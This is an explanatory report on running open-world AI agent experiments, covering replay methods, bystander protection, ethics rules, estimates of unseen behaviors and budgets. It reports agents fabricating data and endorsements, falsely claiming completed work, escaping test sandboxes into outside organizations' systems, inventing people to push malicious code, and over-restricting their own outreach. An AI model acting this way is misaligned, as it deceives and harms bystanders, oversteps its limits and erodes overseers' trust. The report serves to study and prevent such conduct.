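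Surprises can also come from faults in the setup. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* examined a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the average share that agents could pass five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%. To find the faulty tasks, the researchers looked for ones that almost every agent failed and ones that more capable agents failed more often. Similarly, if every model fails at the same point in an open-world experiment, operators should check the tool or the instructions at that point before blaming the agents. Dubois and colleagues mention a safety test whose error messages included the name of a folder, "benchmark", which revealed to the agents that they were in a test, and researchers noticed this only later.

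Reading the logs more closely can narrow down the possible causes, but it rarely shows which one is right. If the agent had written "I should avoid asking for help" in its reasoning, that would support the prompt explanation, although a model's stated reason can have little to do with its action. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* advises against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

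### Branching replay

In a branching replay, an operator restarts the agent many times from a saved moment, changes one factor in some of the copies and compares what they do. This requires a saved state, because a log only records what the agent did. The state should include the exact text sent to the model, the memory files, the contents of the computer, the tools and settings, and the model version. The exact text can be hard to reconstruct afterwards because parts of it can come from the operator, the scaffold and the model's developer.

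For the phone number, the operator would restore the agent to just before it reached that field in Apple's form. Twenty copies would keep the instruction about avoidable requests for help, and twenty would run without it. Each copy would run until it filled in the field, asked for help or moved on, and the operator would stop it before it submitted anything. Someone who doesn't know which copies had the instruction would then count the invented numbers. The counts in this table are made up to illustrate the method.

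| Condition | Invented a number | Did not invent one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Without the instruction | 2 | 18 | 20 |

A Fisher exact test can show whether chance is a good explanation for the difference. The test starts by assuming that the instruction made no difference. In that case, the 11 copies that invented a number could equally well be any 11 of the 40. The probability that exactly k of them had the instruction is

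P(k) = C(20, k) × C(20, 11 − k) / C(40, 11),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives about 1.38% for nine, 0.16% for ten and 0.01% for eleven, or 1.5% altogether. A split this uneven in the opposite direction is just as likely, so chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3.1% of the time.

With these counts, the operator could conclude that the instruction contributed. Two copies invented a number without the instruction, so it would not be the whole explanation, and the operator would still want a check on outgoing forms. If the counts had been 9 and 8, the instruction would look much less important, and the operator should test the model and the memory next. A much smaller replay would have been inconclusive, because with five copies in each condition, similar rates might give counts of 2 and 0, a split that chance produces 44% of the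 time.

The twenty runs should not include the original, because the operator chose this moment after seeing the agent invent a number there. The result also applies only to this moment. To learn whether the instruction makes the agent invent facts in general, the operator would need to repeat the replay with other missing information, such as a postal address or a tax number.

To remove the instruction, the operator would also have to delete any copy the agent had saved in its memory file. The prompt in CRUX #1 also told the agent that it was being evaluated, so deleting the whole passage would remove both that notice and the penalty for requests. To separate their effects, a third group could be told about the evaluation but not about the penalty.

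Replaying from just before the form also misses any earlier effect of the instruction. The agent might have decided at the start to avoid contacting the team, and every copy would inherit that decision. To measure the full effect, the operator would have to run the copies from the beginning, which would be practical for CRUX #1 because the agent reached submission in 45 minutes for about $25.

### Fresh copies and veterans

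Comparing a fresh copy of an agent with one that has a long history shows how much of a behavior depends on memory. AI Village reports that o3 still made up plausible data when it started with an empty memory file. When asked to create a Twitter account, it got stuck and made up a name and password. When asked to create a personal website, it invented a person called Alex Doe. The other agents had the same general scaffold but didn't do this, so the model is the most likely cause.

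Memory may still explain why o3 later took the data to be real. The Village's team suspected that o3 lost the fact that the data was made up when its notes were compressed. They checked how often each model invented placeholder data and later forgot it was fake, and o3 did so much more often than the others. Better notes might therefore stop o3 from believing its own placeholders without stopping it from creating them.

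If a similar comparison showed that copies with Gemini 2.5 Pro's old notes believed they were trapped and fresh copies did not, the next step would be to find which notes caused the belief. Removing half of the notes at a time would find one harmful note among 64 in six rounds. This method fails if the belief depends on several notes together, which is quite possible when an agent has recorded the same complaint many times.

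The Claude agents' emails show how a second campaign can help test an explanation when nobody has saved the agent's state. The agents turned a charity's rejection of their benefits checker into an endorsement after Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that the rejection was "social proof". Claude Opus 4.1's memory contained both that claim and its own correct note of the rejection, and it still told outsiders that the charity had validated the tool. Sonnet 4.5's message may have misled the others, but an error by another agent wasn't necessary for the behavior, because the agents also invented claims without such a message when they promoted their puzzle game within two weeks of the first campaign.

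The same emails are weaker evidence of differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven truthful emails, but the Claude agents typically wrote five to ten before they began to make things up. Gemini might have done the same if it had sent dozens. In a fair comparison, each model would run the same campaign and send the same number of emails.

### What replay cannot restore

An operator replaying a run can restore the agent's files but cannot reset what the people it dealt with remember. If the replayed agent sends a different email, the original reply no longer fits, and the recipient, if contacted again, would remember the first email. Apple's reviewers had no substantive objections to the CRUX #1 app, so replaying the saved run cannot show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

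Operators can have another language model play the person missing from a replay. This helps test whether an agent gives in to a particular kind of pressure, but the replies will be typical of a model. A real reviewer might misunderstand the app, ask an odd question or not answer. Operators can therefore use a replay with simulated people to explain a decision the agent made, but not to predict how the whole episode would have unfolded.

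Other parts of the setting change. Websites update, accounts get banned, and reports of the original experiment may appear online. Once developers retire a model, nobody can replay the agent unless the model's weights are public. Operators can reduce these problems by saving the pages the agent saw and running replays within days of the surprise. These steps should be enough for decisions that depend mostly on text the agent has already received, like what to enter in a phone number field.

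## Protecting people who did not agree to take part

An operator can restart an agent from a saved state but cannot take back an email the agent has sent. The recipients are often bystanders who never agreed to take part. Most bystanders so far have lost only a little time or patience. In 2026, however, agents under test got into the computer systems of several organizations, some of which did not know until the testers told them.

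### Unwanted email

In autumn 2025, four of AI Village's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists to promote their benefits checker and puzzle game. AI Village reports that only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. One email claimed that many teachers already used the game as a daily warm-up. Another told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer International had tested how fast the benefits checker loaded, when Heifer had only declined the agents' requests. Heifer's staff had to answer the agents, and strangers then read endorsements in its name.

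The email addresses that agents invented protected more people than any guardrail did, and that protection disappears as agents improve. On December 25, 2025, while pursuing a goal to perform acts of kindness, Claude Opus 4.5 found a real address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, and thanked him for his work. Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the Village's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. In the previous half hour, the agent had thanked two other programming language designers, and it was already considering whom to write to next. Pike responded with a furious public post.

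In its own account of the 300 emails, AI Village focused on whether they were true. Willison thinks this misses the point, since agents will obviously make mistakes. He objects to letting agents email strangers without human review, because he thinks taking up a stranger's time should remain "a uniquely human decision". He also criticized the sender's name, "Claude Opus 4.5", which led some people to blame Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment.

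Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not really worked out what to do about it. The team changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited email, and he conceded that it probably should have done so during the poverty campaign. He expected the emails to waste very little time but admitted that people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. He is probably right about the time, since a thank-you note takes less than a minute to read. But Pike was angry at getting thanks from a machine at all, and an operator who considers only wasted time will miss that kind of harm.

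Willison realized that disabling the agents' email accounts, his first idea, would not have been enough, because an agent with a browser could sign up for a free account elsewhere. The operators therefore had to rely partly on instructions. The approval tool that the Village later introduced also works only if the model obeys. According to Binksmith, if the operators deny a request, a prompt tells the agent not to go ahead.

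### Study participants and app reviewers

The Village's goal to run an experiment on human subjects could also have harmed people through false promises. AI Village's *Research Robots* reports that the agents were committed to a design that would have promised participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval that the agents didn't have. The operators asked them to reconsider before they recruited anyone, so the 39 people who eventually answered the survey never received those promises. GPT-5 wrote its own survey with false promises of payment and an ethics review board, but never shared it. The operators' intervention also encouraged unsolicited email to other people, because it reminded the agents that they could use email to find participants. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a large email campaign, mostly to invented addresses.

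In CRUX #1, Kapoor and colleagues submitted only one app to limit the burden on Apple's reviewers. They also told Apple's product security team about their results four weeks before publishing them, to give Apple time to prepare for agents that submit apps in large numbers.

The notice came after Apple's staff had reviewed the app, so it did not amount to consent. Telling the reviewers beforehand could have changed how they treated the submission, which would have weakened the test. A team could instead tell a senior contact at the company before the run and ask that person not to inform the reviewers. The company could then refuse the experiment, and if it agreed, the reviewers would still behave normally.

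### Test agents that reached outside systems

Cybersecurity tests measure how well a model can break into computers, so developers know which protections it needs before release. The targets should be simulated, and testers often switch off the filters that block such activity in public products. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in these tests had acted against real people or organizations. The tests weren't meant to be open-world experiments, but they show what can happen when operators rely on a sealed environment or a model's training to protect outsiders.

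OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their own access keys, so the test created work for people who had no connection to OpenAI.

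Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that in six of them, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In the most serious case, the agent reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not notify the organizations until July 27, four days after its review began. The two it could reach had not noticed the incidents. At this rate of about one in 23,500 runs, a team that made a few hundred runs would probably never see such an event.

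These incidents began when Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access. They did have it, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. The models treated the real systems they came across as part of the simulation. An older model carried on even after it had recognized in its reasoning that the systems were real, while the newest model stopped. The same confusion could harm people in an open-world experiment. Some of AI Village's agents have described their real surroundings as a simulation, and an agent that thinks a charity's staff are characters in a test has less reason to be truthful with them.

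AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models that were deliberately given internet access so they could download tools. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. The worst was an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project, in which the agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. A human rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users involved.

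Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). That percentage is not a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate, because the runs influenced each other. Some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

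| Organization | What it stopped | What it changed or planned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | Tighter security around its models, and a published independent review |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | A real-time filter that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person |
| AISI | All runs of the evaluation, within an hour of the alert | A justification for any internet access, live monitoring, and checks that tasks are solvable |

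The table draws partly on Nolan (2026), who reported in Fortune on the pauses in training, and on ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds rules for outside testers who use the company's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, these tests should have no internet access. Every prompt should state what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim about the setup, which may turn out to be false. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution and monitor the agent as it works.

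In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By the end of August, after investigating further, it also blamed the models' willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a later follow-up, it acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Operators outside the company therefore shouldn't rely on a developer's release tests to predict how an agent will treat strangers.

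Operators can follow some of these rules in any experiment, such as stating limits and monitoring agents live. In open-world experiments, though, they can't cut off the internet without ending the contact they want to study, and requiring a solvable task would exclude goals such as reducing global poverty. AI Village says it has not seen its agents turn to desperate strategies when given impossible goals. It suspects this is because nobody rewards or selects them for success, but it hasn't tested that explanation.

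### What research ethics covers

The Common Rule is the main US regulation on research with people, and it applies to studies that the federal government conducts or funds. A person counts as a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them, or uses their identifiable private information. An ethics board reviews such studies, and participants normally have to give informed consent, but the board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impractical.

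The 39 people who answered the Village's survey fit this definition. Pike's case is less clear, because the operators were studying the agent that wrote to him and had no research question about him. Hugging Face would not qualify, since it is a company. The rule fits bystanders poorly because a study can harm them without collecting data on them. Charities and companies that take no federal money may not have to follow the rule.

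The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, is a better guide. It adapts older principles of medical and behavioral research to studies of computers and networks. Researchers who follow it must identify everyone their work could affect, weigh the likely harms and benefits for them, and plan how to repair any harm that occurs. It adds a principle of respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and results. Researchers following these principles would consider the maintainer of a software project or the staff of a charity from the start, but the report is not binding.

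Ethics review also may not protect people when a study changes after approval. In 2025 the University of Zurich faced criticism over an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Researchers used AI to post there under invented personas, including a trauma victim. According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, the ethics board had approved arguments based on values. The researchers then switched to replies tailored to guesses about each user's age, race and politics without seeking approval for the change. Reddit threatened legal action.

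Improve the News' *Reddit Threatens Legal Action Over Secret AI Bot Experiment* summarizes the main defense of secrecy, which is that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. This is a real problem in research on persuasion, where the users' reactions are the data. The defense is weaker for experiments on agents, because researchers can learn a great deal from what an agent writes even if nobody receives it.

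The Zurich researchers changed their plan after approval, and in an open-world experiment the agents can change the plan themselves, as they did when they designed a study with payments nobody could make. A review board can't approve every message in advance, but it can limit whom the agents contact and what they promise, and require the operators to come back to the board if an agent breaks a limit.

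AI researchers often neglect even ordinary protections for participants. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, examined papers from two major conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS. About 9% appeared to have collected original data from people, and fewer than a quarter of these reported practices such as independent ethical review and informed consent. Some teams may have followed these practices without reporting them.

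### Limits on whom agents contact

The strictest safeguard is to let agents contact only people who have opted in. AI Village comes close to this with a second, smaller Village of 11 agents that people can choose to join. Opt-in contact protects strangers well but probably prevents more surprises than any other safeguard. Volunteers know they are talking to an AI and usually find the experiment interesting, so they won't respond like a busy charity worker. An operator can recover some of the surprises by letting the agent pick any recipient, blocking messages to anyone who hasn't enrolled, and logging whom it tried to reach.

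Having a person approve first messages is a better tradeoff for most experiments. The agent writes to anyone it chooses, and the message waits in a queue until a person decides whether to send it. The comparison below shows what an operator would learn from the same message under three designs.

| Design | What the operator learns | What the stranger receives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends freely | Recipient, text, reasoning, any reply, and how the agent uses the reply | Every message |
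| A person approves first messages | Recipient, text, reasoning, how the agent responds to a refusal, and replies to approved messages | Only approved messages |
| The agent has no email | Whether the agent looks for another way to send | Nothing, unless the agent finds one |

If the operators had held back the Village's 300 emails, they would still have seen the invented addresses, the false endorsements and the drift from accurate to inaccurate claims after five to ten messages, because all of this was in the text the agents wrote. They would have lost the replies, including Heifer's rejection. But an operator could have kept that reply too by approving an honest first email to Heifer and holding back the exaggerated ones that followed.

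Refusing a message can also produce surprising behavior, because the agent may reword it, give up, send it anyway or falsely report that it was sent. Reviewing 300 drafts at two minutes each would take a modest ten hours of staff time.

Requiring approval may lead agents to attempt less. In August 2026, AI Village reported that its GPT-5.6 agents had begun to limit their outreach more strictly than their prompts required. One of them filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, although its goal was to contact other AI agents. The approval rule may have encouraged this, or the models may already have had this tendency. Operators could test this by giving fresh copies of the agent the same goal with and without the rule, and holding back the messages from both groups.

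For most experiments it seems better to tell the agent that its messages are held in a queue. Hiding the queue would avoid discouraging the agent, but it would then wait for replies that can't come, and the setup would be as deceptive as Claudius's simulated email tool.

Approving only an agent's first message to each person does not stop it from lying in later messages, or in replies to people who wrote first. An operator can catch much of this by having a monitor hold any reply that contains a factual claim or promise the agent cannot trace to a source.

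Caps on volume limit the number of people affected when other safeguards fail. A limit of 20 emails per agent would have cut the total sent by the four Claude agents from about 300 to 80, and would still have shown when their claims began to drift. It would have missed some of the later exaggerations, which grew over dozens of emails. It would not have spared Pike, who received only one message. Spending caps mainly protect the operator, although a low limit also stops an agent from placing large orders with a small supplier and then canceling them. Spending caps produce less surprising behavior when that behavior depends on a large budget, such as hiring staff.

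Software can enforce a cap on one email account, but an agent with an open browser may be able to create another account. Operators who need a firm limit have to restrict which websites the agent can use to send or post anything.

### Disclosure, complaints and stopping

The email Pike received named the model and the project, and ended with a notice that he was dealing with an AI system. The email was still unwelcome, but these details let him and others find out who was responsible. The sender's name should identify the operator as well as the model. Doing so here would have prevented the confusion about Anthropic.

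Telling people they are dealing with an AI somewhat reduces the yield of surprising behavior, because people treat an AI differently and may ignore it. If the operator's software adds the notice to every message automatically, reviewers can still see whether the agent itself said it was an AI, left it out or pretended to be a person. This works less well on the phone or in a video call. Luna, the San Francisco store's agent, did not tell its first two hires at the outset that an AI would be their only boss, according to SFist. Felix Johnson, one of the employees, asked during hiring whether he would ever speak to a human, and Luna said no. A sentence in the job advertisement would have informed every applicant.

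Giving people a named person to complain to barely reduces the amount of surprising behavior an experiment finds, and can increase it, because recipients notice things that are hard to see in a log. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 claimed to have sent outreach emails and set up an Instagram page for its store, a fan wrote to point out that it had done neither. But complaints can't replace the operator's own checks, since the organizations Anthropic reached did not know anything had happened to them. The operator has to look for harm and notify the people affected.

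Agents also need someone to contact. AI Village puts a help address in every agent's prompt, while the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident had neither instructions nor a way to reach their researchers. A help address won't stop an agent determined to finish its task, but it gives a stuck agent a legitimate alternative to causing harm.

A stop control lets the operator halt every agent and close its outside connections at once. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun about three days earlier. Operators can't use a stop control in time if monitoring is slow to detect a problem, so both AISI and Anthropic added live monitoring. Stopping a run loses whatever the agent would have done next, and false alarms add to that loss. Replaying the run from the moment of the stop with simulated people can recover much of the lost behavior without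 putting strangers at risk.

### Workers at the shops

Employees at an agent-run shop agree to work for an AI, but they depend on it in ways visitors do not. Andon Labs formally employs the people who work at its San Francisco store. SFist quotes the company as saying that these workers have guaranteed pay, fair wages and "full legal protections", and that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

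These protections only slightly reduce how much surprising behavior an experiment produces. Luna still made mistakes with schedules, time off and attendance, and Andon Labs could record all of them. The researchers don't see what would happen if an agent failed to pay someone, but they can learn whether it would make that mistake by checking its payroll instructions before a person carries them out. Guaranteed pay may also make workers more patient with a disorganized manager, so the store is weaker evidence of how staff would respond without that guarantee.

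Applicants whom the agent rejects never sign a contract, so employment does not protect them. Being employed also didn't protect the worker whose salary Luna posted in a public Slack channel. Workers need a direct way to reach someone at the company who has the authority to overrule the agent.

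## Estimating the yield and dividing a budget

Every extra run costs money and can affect more bystanders, so an operator needs to estimate what another run would find. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a forest survey missed. Software testers have borrowed the ecologists' formulas, and operators can apply them to surprises too, though with far less data.

### The chance of seeing a behavior

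If a behavior occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for repeated attacks. With ten runs, the chance is 65% for a behavior that occurs in one run out of ten, but only 10% for one that occurs in one run out of a hundred.

The same formula shows that a few clean runs are weak evidence that a behavior is rare. Suppose that no agent contacts a stranger in ten runs. Setting the chance of ten clean runs, (1 − p)^10, equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 26%. When the number of runs, n, is larger, the bound is close to 3/n, so 30 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to 10%.

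Some situations are much more likely than others to produce the behavior, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query to a model its own probability p_i. The chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). For example, 99 queries at 0.1% each have a 9% chance of producing it at least once, and adding one query at 20% raises this to 28%.

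One method measures the probability that each query in a small test produces the behavior, then fits a line through the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When 900 queries were used to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

This method is useful once a surprise has been observed. If an agent has invented a phone number on a form, the operator could write several hundred similar forms, measure how often the model invents something on each, and forecast the highest rate among many thousands of such forms. The method can't find new surprises, because someone has to specify the behavior first. Jones and colleagues tested single prompts, not weeks of work, and assumed that later queries would resemble the tested ones.

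### The chance of a new kind

Operators looking for surprises don't know in advance which behaviors will occur, but they can learn something from how often each kind has occurred so far. Suppose reviewers find 30 incidents and sort them into 12 kinds. Five kinds occurred once, three twice and the other four more often.

The Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next incident is of a new kind at about f1/n, where n is the number of incidents and f1 is the number of kinds seen once. With 30 incidents and five kinds seen once, the chance is 5/30, or about 17%. If we set aside each incident in turn and compare it with the other 29, exactly five of the 30 would have been new.

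Anne Chao's formula estimates the total number of kinds as S + f1²/(2 × f2), where S is the number of kinds seen, and f1 and f2 are the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. Here it gives 12 + 25/6, or about 16, so roughly four kinds remain unseen. The formula is exact if all the rare kinds are equally rare. If each has a small expected count λ, the numbers of kinds seen zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so f1²/(2 × f2) equals the number seen zero times. When some kinds are much rarer than others, the result is only a lower bound, as Böhme (2018) explains in *STADS*. Another formula in his survey of these methods gives about 19 kinds for the same data.

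The counts can also predict what more money would buy. If f0 is the estimated number of unseen kinds, then m more incidents should add about

f0 × [1 − (1 − f1/(n × f0 + f1))^m]

new kinds. In the example, f0 is about 4.2, so 30 more incidents would add about three kinds to the first 12. Doubling the experiment would therefore add only a quarter as many kinds as the first half found. Ecologists advise against extrapolating much further than that.

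All of these figures are rough. The mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is below 1/n, so with 30 incidents the typical error could be as large as 18 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a stricter guarantee from earlier work that, with 95% confidence, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/n). For 30 incidents this bound is 96 percentage points, so it excludes almost no possible values. An operator would need about 2,600 incidents to bring the bound below ten points.

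The results also depend on how finely reviewers sort the incidents. If they split one of the kinds seen twice into two, there would be 13 kinds, with seven seen once and two seen twice. The chance of a new kind would rise to 23% and the estimated total to about 25. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect when sorting units of text by how many words they share. Under a strict matching rule, nearly every unit was its own kind and the total looked unbounded. A looser rule gave totals of about 191 for one task and 550 for another.

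Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest counting a failure as new only if the fixes already in place would not have prevented it. Under this rule, an invented phone number and an invented email address could count as one kind of failure, because checking the source of every outgoing fact would catch both. Archiving an inbox without answering anyone would be another kind, because that check would not prevent it.

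### When to stop

The time since the last surprise is a poor guide to whether an experiment is finished. Böhme showed this with fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to provoke crashes. He treated each input as an animal and each path through the program's code as a species. After 12 hours of one test on an image library, the tool had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours, it had last found one 31 seconds earlier, which suggested that the search was going better than before.

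According to Chao's formula, after 12 hours the tool had found about 78% of the paths it could reach, and after 24 hours it had found 98%. Six more days of fuzzing raised the estimate by only two percentage points.

Checking the estimate after every run also causes a problem, because a developer who stops the first time it looks low will sometimes stop when it is low only by chance. Li and colleagues designed a bound that stays valid however often someone checks it. The method keeps a score of the evidence against each possible value of the chance of a new failure. The score rises slightly after a session without a new failure and falls sharply after a session with one, and the developer rules out a value once its score is high enough. On a set of real coding-agent sessions, this bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

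A low chance of seeing a new kind of behavior only means that this setup has little left to show. Böhme compares the problem to a net that can't catch animals smaller than its mesh. Similarly, a simulated shop with no staff will never show an agent forgetting to schedule workers.

The estimates also assume that the probabilities stay roughly the same. In another test on the same library, Böhme's formula predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the code after 15 minutes, but the fuzzer covered 83.3% because it had learned from its earlier inputs and gained access to new parts of the program. Agents can do the same. When AI Village's agents switched from clicking chess pieces to sending moves directly, they became able to use a chess engine, and counting their earlier misclicks would not have predicted this change.

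### Why incidents in one run are not independent

Incidents in the same run share a memory file, a model and a history, so one cause can produce many of them. In one week, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded hostile attacks on its computer 58 times because of a single false belief. Adding those 58 incidents to the 30 in the example, as a kind already seen, would cut the estimated chance of a new kind from 17% to about 6%, even though we would have learned nothing about what else could happen. One mistake can also have the opposite effect by leading to several new kinds of behavior that would never have occurred separately.

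It is better to count each kind once per run, however often it appears there. Böhme describes a version of Chao's formula for this, in which f1 is the number of kinds seen in exactly one run and f2 the number seen in exactly two. Suppose the 30 incidents came from ten runs, and that eight kinds appeared in one run, three in two runs and one in four runs. The estimated total is then 12 + 64/6, or about 23 kinds, compared with 16 before. An eleventh run would add about 0.7 new kinds, which is useful for budgeting because the operator pays for runs.

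With only one run, every kind appears in exactly one run, and the formula can't estimate how many remain. This applies to AI Village and Andon Market, however many incidents they record. An operator with several runs can check the result by repeating the calculation with a different unit, such as weeks, in place of runs. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes this check for software testing. If the totals differ widely, the operator shouldn't rely on either.

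### Many short runs or a few long ones

Suppose an operator has 40 weeks of running time. One behavior depends on the agent's early choices and occurs in 5% of runs. Another appears only after week 8 and occurs in 10% of the runs that last long enough. The table shows the chance of seeing each behavior at least once.

| Plan | Early behavior | Late behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 4-week runs | 40% | 0% |
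| Two 20-week runs | 10% | 19% |
| Five 4-week runs and one 20-week run | 26% | 10% |
| Four 10-week runs | 19% | 34%, if it appears by week 10 |

If an experiment could show many early and late behaviors, ten short runs would find more of them than two long runs unless there were at least 1.6 late behaviors for every early one. Nobody knows the real ratio. If the early behavior could begin in any four-week period, a 20-week run would give it five chances, and both plans would have a 40% chance of finding it.

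Software testing gives some reason to prefer short runs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which code coverage tended to grow logarithmically, so each doubling of the running time added about the same amount. If surprises followed this pattern, weeks 9 to 16 would add only about as many as weeks 5 to 8. But the pattern may not hold for agents that do things with slow consequences, such as hiring staff or building a reputation.

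Four 10-week runs do well in the table because each is only slightly longer than the late behavior requires. An operator who suspects that a behavior needs about eight weeks of history should therefore repeat a 10-week run instead of extending one run to 20 weeks.

In a simulation, the operator could also run one agent for eight weeks, save its state and continue eight copies for four weeks each. This takes 40 weeks too, and all eight copies would reach the period when the late behavior can occur. But they share their first eight weeks, so if the behavior depends on something that happened then, perhaps all of them will show it or none will.

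### What the experiments cost

Kapoor and colleagues found that the reported costs of open-world evaluations range from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relationship to task difficulty. Most reports leave out staff time.

| Experiment | Reported cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CRUX #1 | About $1,000 | $25 to build and submit the app, and about $975 to check on Apple's review |
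| C compiler | About $20,000 | Model use over two weeks |
| AI Village | About $50,000 a year, rising to about $10,000 a month by June 2026 | Running the agents |
| Andon Market | $100,000 | The agent's starting balance |

CRUX #1 was expensive mainly because its agent woke every five minutes instead of every 30. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that changes to the scaffold could have cut the cost by a factor of ten. Operators should therefore decide how often an agent wakes before deciding how long it runs. Setup also took about eight hours of staff time and $50 of model use.

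A shop's starting balance is a poor guide to its full cost. Andon Market's rent alone will come to $270,000 over its three-year lease. Observer reports that Luna, the store's agent, estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 and monthly revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. Etailment later reported around $20,000 in revenue by mid-September, or less than $4,000 a month, so an agent's own forecast is a poor basis for a budget.

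Reading agents' logs can cost more than running the agents. In AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 176 actions per active hour. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each action needs about 15 minutes to read an hour of logs, which costs about $19 at $75 an hour. Running the Village costs roughly $8 per agent-hour, assuming 15 agents that work four hours each weekday. An operator who spends the whole budget on agents will therefore be able to read very little of what they do.

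A cheaper model can sometimes be the better use of a budget. Jones and colleagues searched for queries that make a model misbehave, and compared having a cheap model write many queries with having a model that costs 10 to 100 times as much write fewer. In one example, the cheap model was the better choice because it could write ten times as many queries. Their forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. An operator who uses models to play customers in a simulation could run a small test of a cheap and an expensive model before choosing.

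### Choices that clash

Six design choices that an operator can either use or leave out make 64 combinations, and testing each combination five times would take 320 runs. Adding one choice at a time to a basic setup takes only 35 runs, but it can't show how the choices affect each other, and some of them clash.

When an agent has a vague goal and meets hostile visitors, it is hard to tell what caused its behavior. If an agent with no clear task gives away its stock after a visitor asks for it, it may have yielded to pressure or decided that generosity was a reasonable goal. Giving the agent a clear goal before inviting hostile visitors solves this problem, because the visitors then have a definite goal to make it abandon.

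Real money also combines badly with minimal help, because a clumsy agent makes expensive mistakes. People then step in more often, and the log ends up recording what they did. Hostile visitors also make a real shop less realistic.

Groups that mix different models are easier to study in short runs. In long runs, the agents' memories fill up with each other's claims, so replacing one agent with a fresh copy doesn't remove the original's influence.

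Broad permissions work well with hostile visitors on a disposable machine, where the visitors can test whatever the agent is able to do. Long runs work well with a fixed goal, because reviewers can tell whether the agent is slowly drifting from it.

### A staged plan

An operator can start in a simulation, where mistakes harm nobody, and use the results to prepare for contact with people. The budget below shows how this might work with $100,000, assuming one agent per run working 20 hours a week at the rates estimated above.

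| Stage | Runs | Model use | Staff time | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 60 one-week runs | $9,600 | 200 hours, $15,000 | None | $24,600 |
| Consenting visitors | Eight two-week runs | $2,560 | 144 hours, $10,800 | $10,000 to pay 20 visitors | $23,360 |
| Limited public contact | Two 12-week runs | $3,840 | 256 hours, $19,200 | $4,000 for the agent to spend | $27,040 |
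| Reserve | Replays and repeated stages | | | | $25,000 |

Staff time accounts for 60% of spending on the three stages, even though reviewers read only a third of the simulated runs in full and use a scanner for the rest.

**Simulation.** The operator writes down the expected behaviors, does a few practice runs to remove faults, and then tries different goals and permissions in many short runs. A simulation can be as rich as ASIWorld, the survival game by Lin and colleagues, where agents trade, explore dungeons together and write programs that keep running between model calls. But the agents all share one copy of the world, so an operator who wants independent runs would need a separate copy for each. The game also has a fixed amount of content, including 23 dungeon floors, so a drop in new kinds of behavior might only mean that the agents had seen most of the game.

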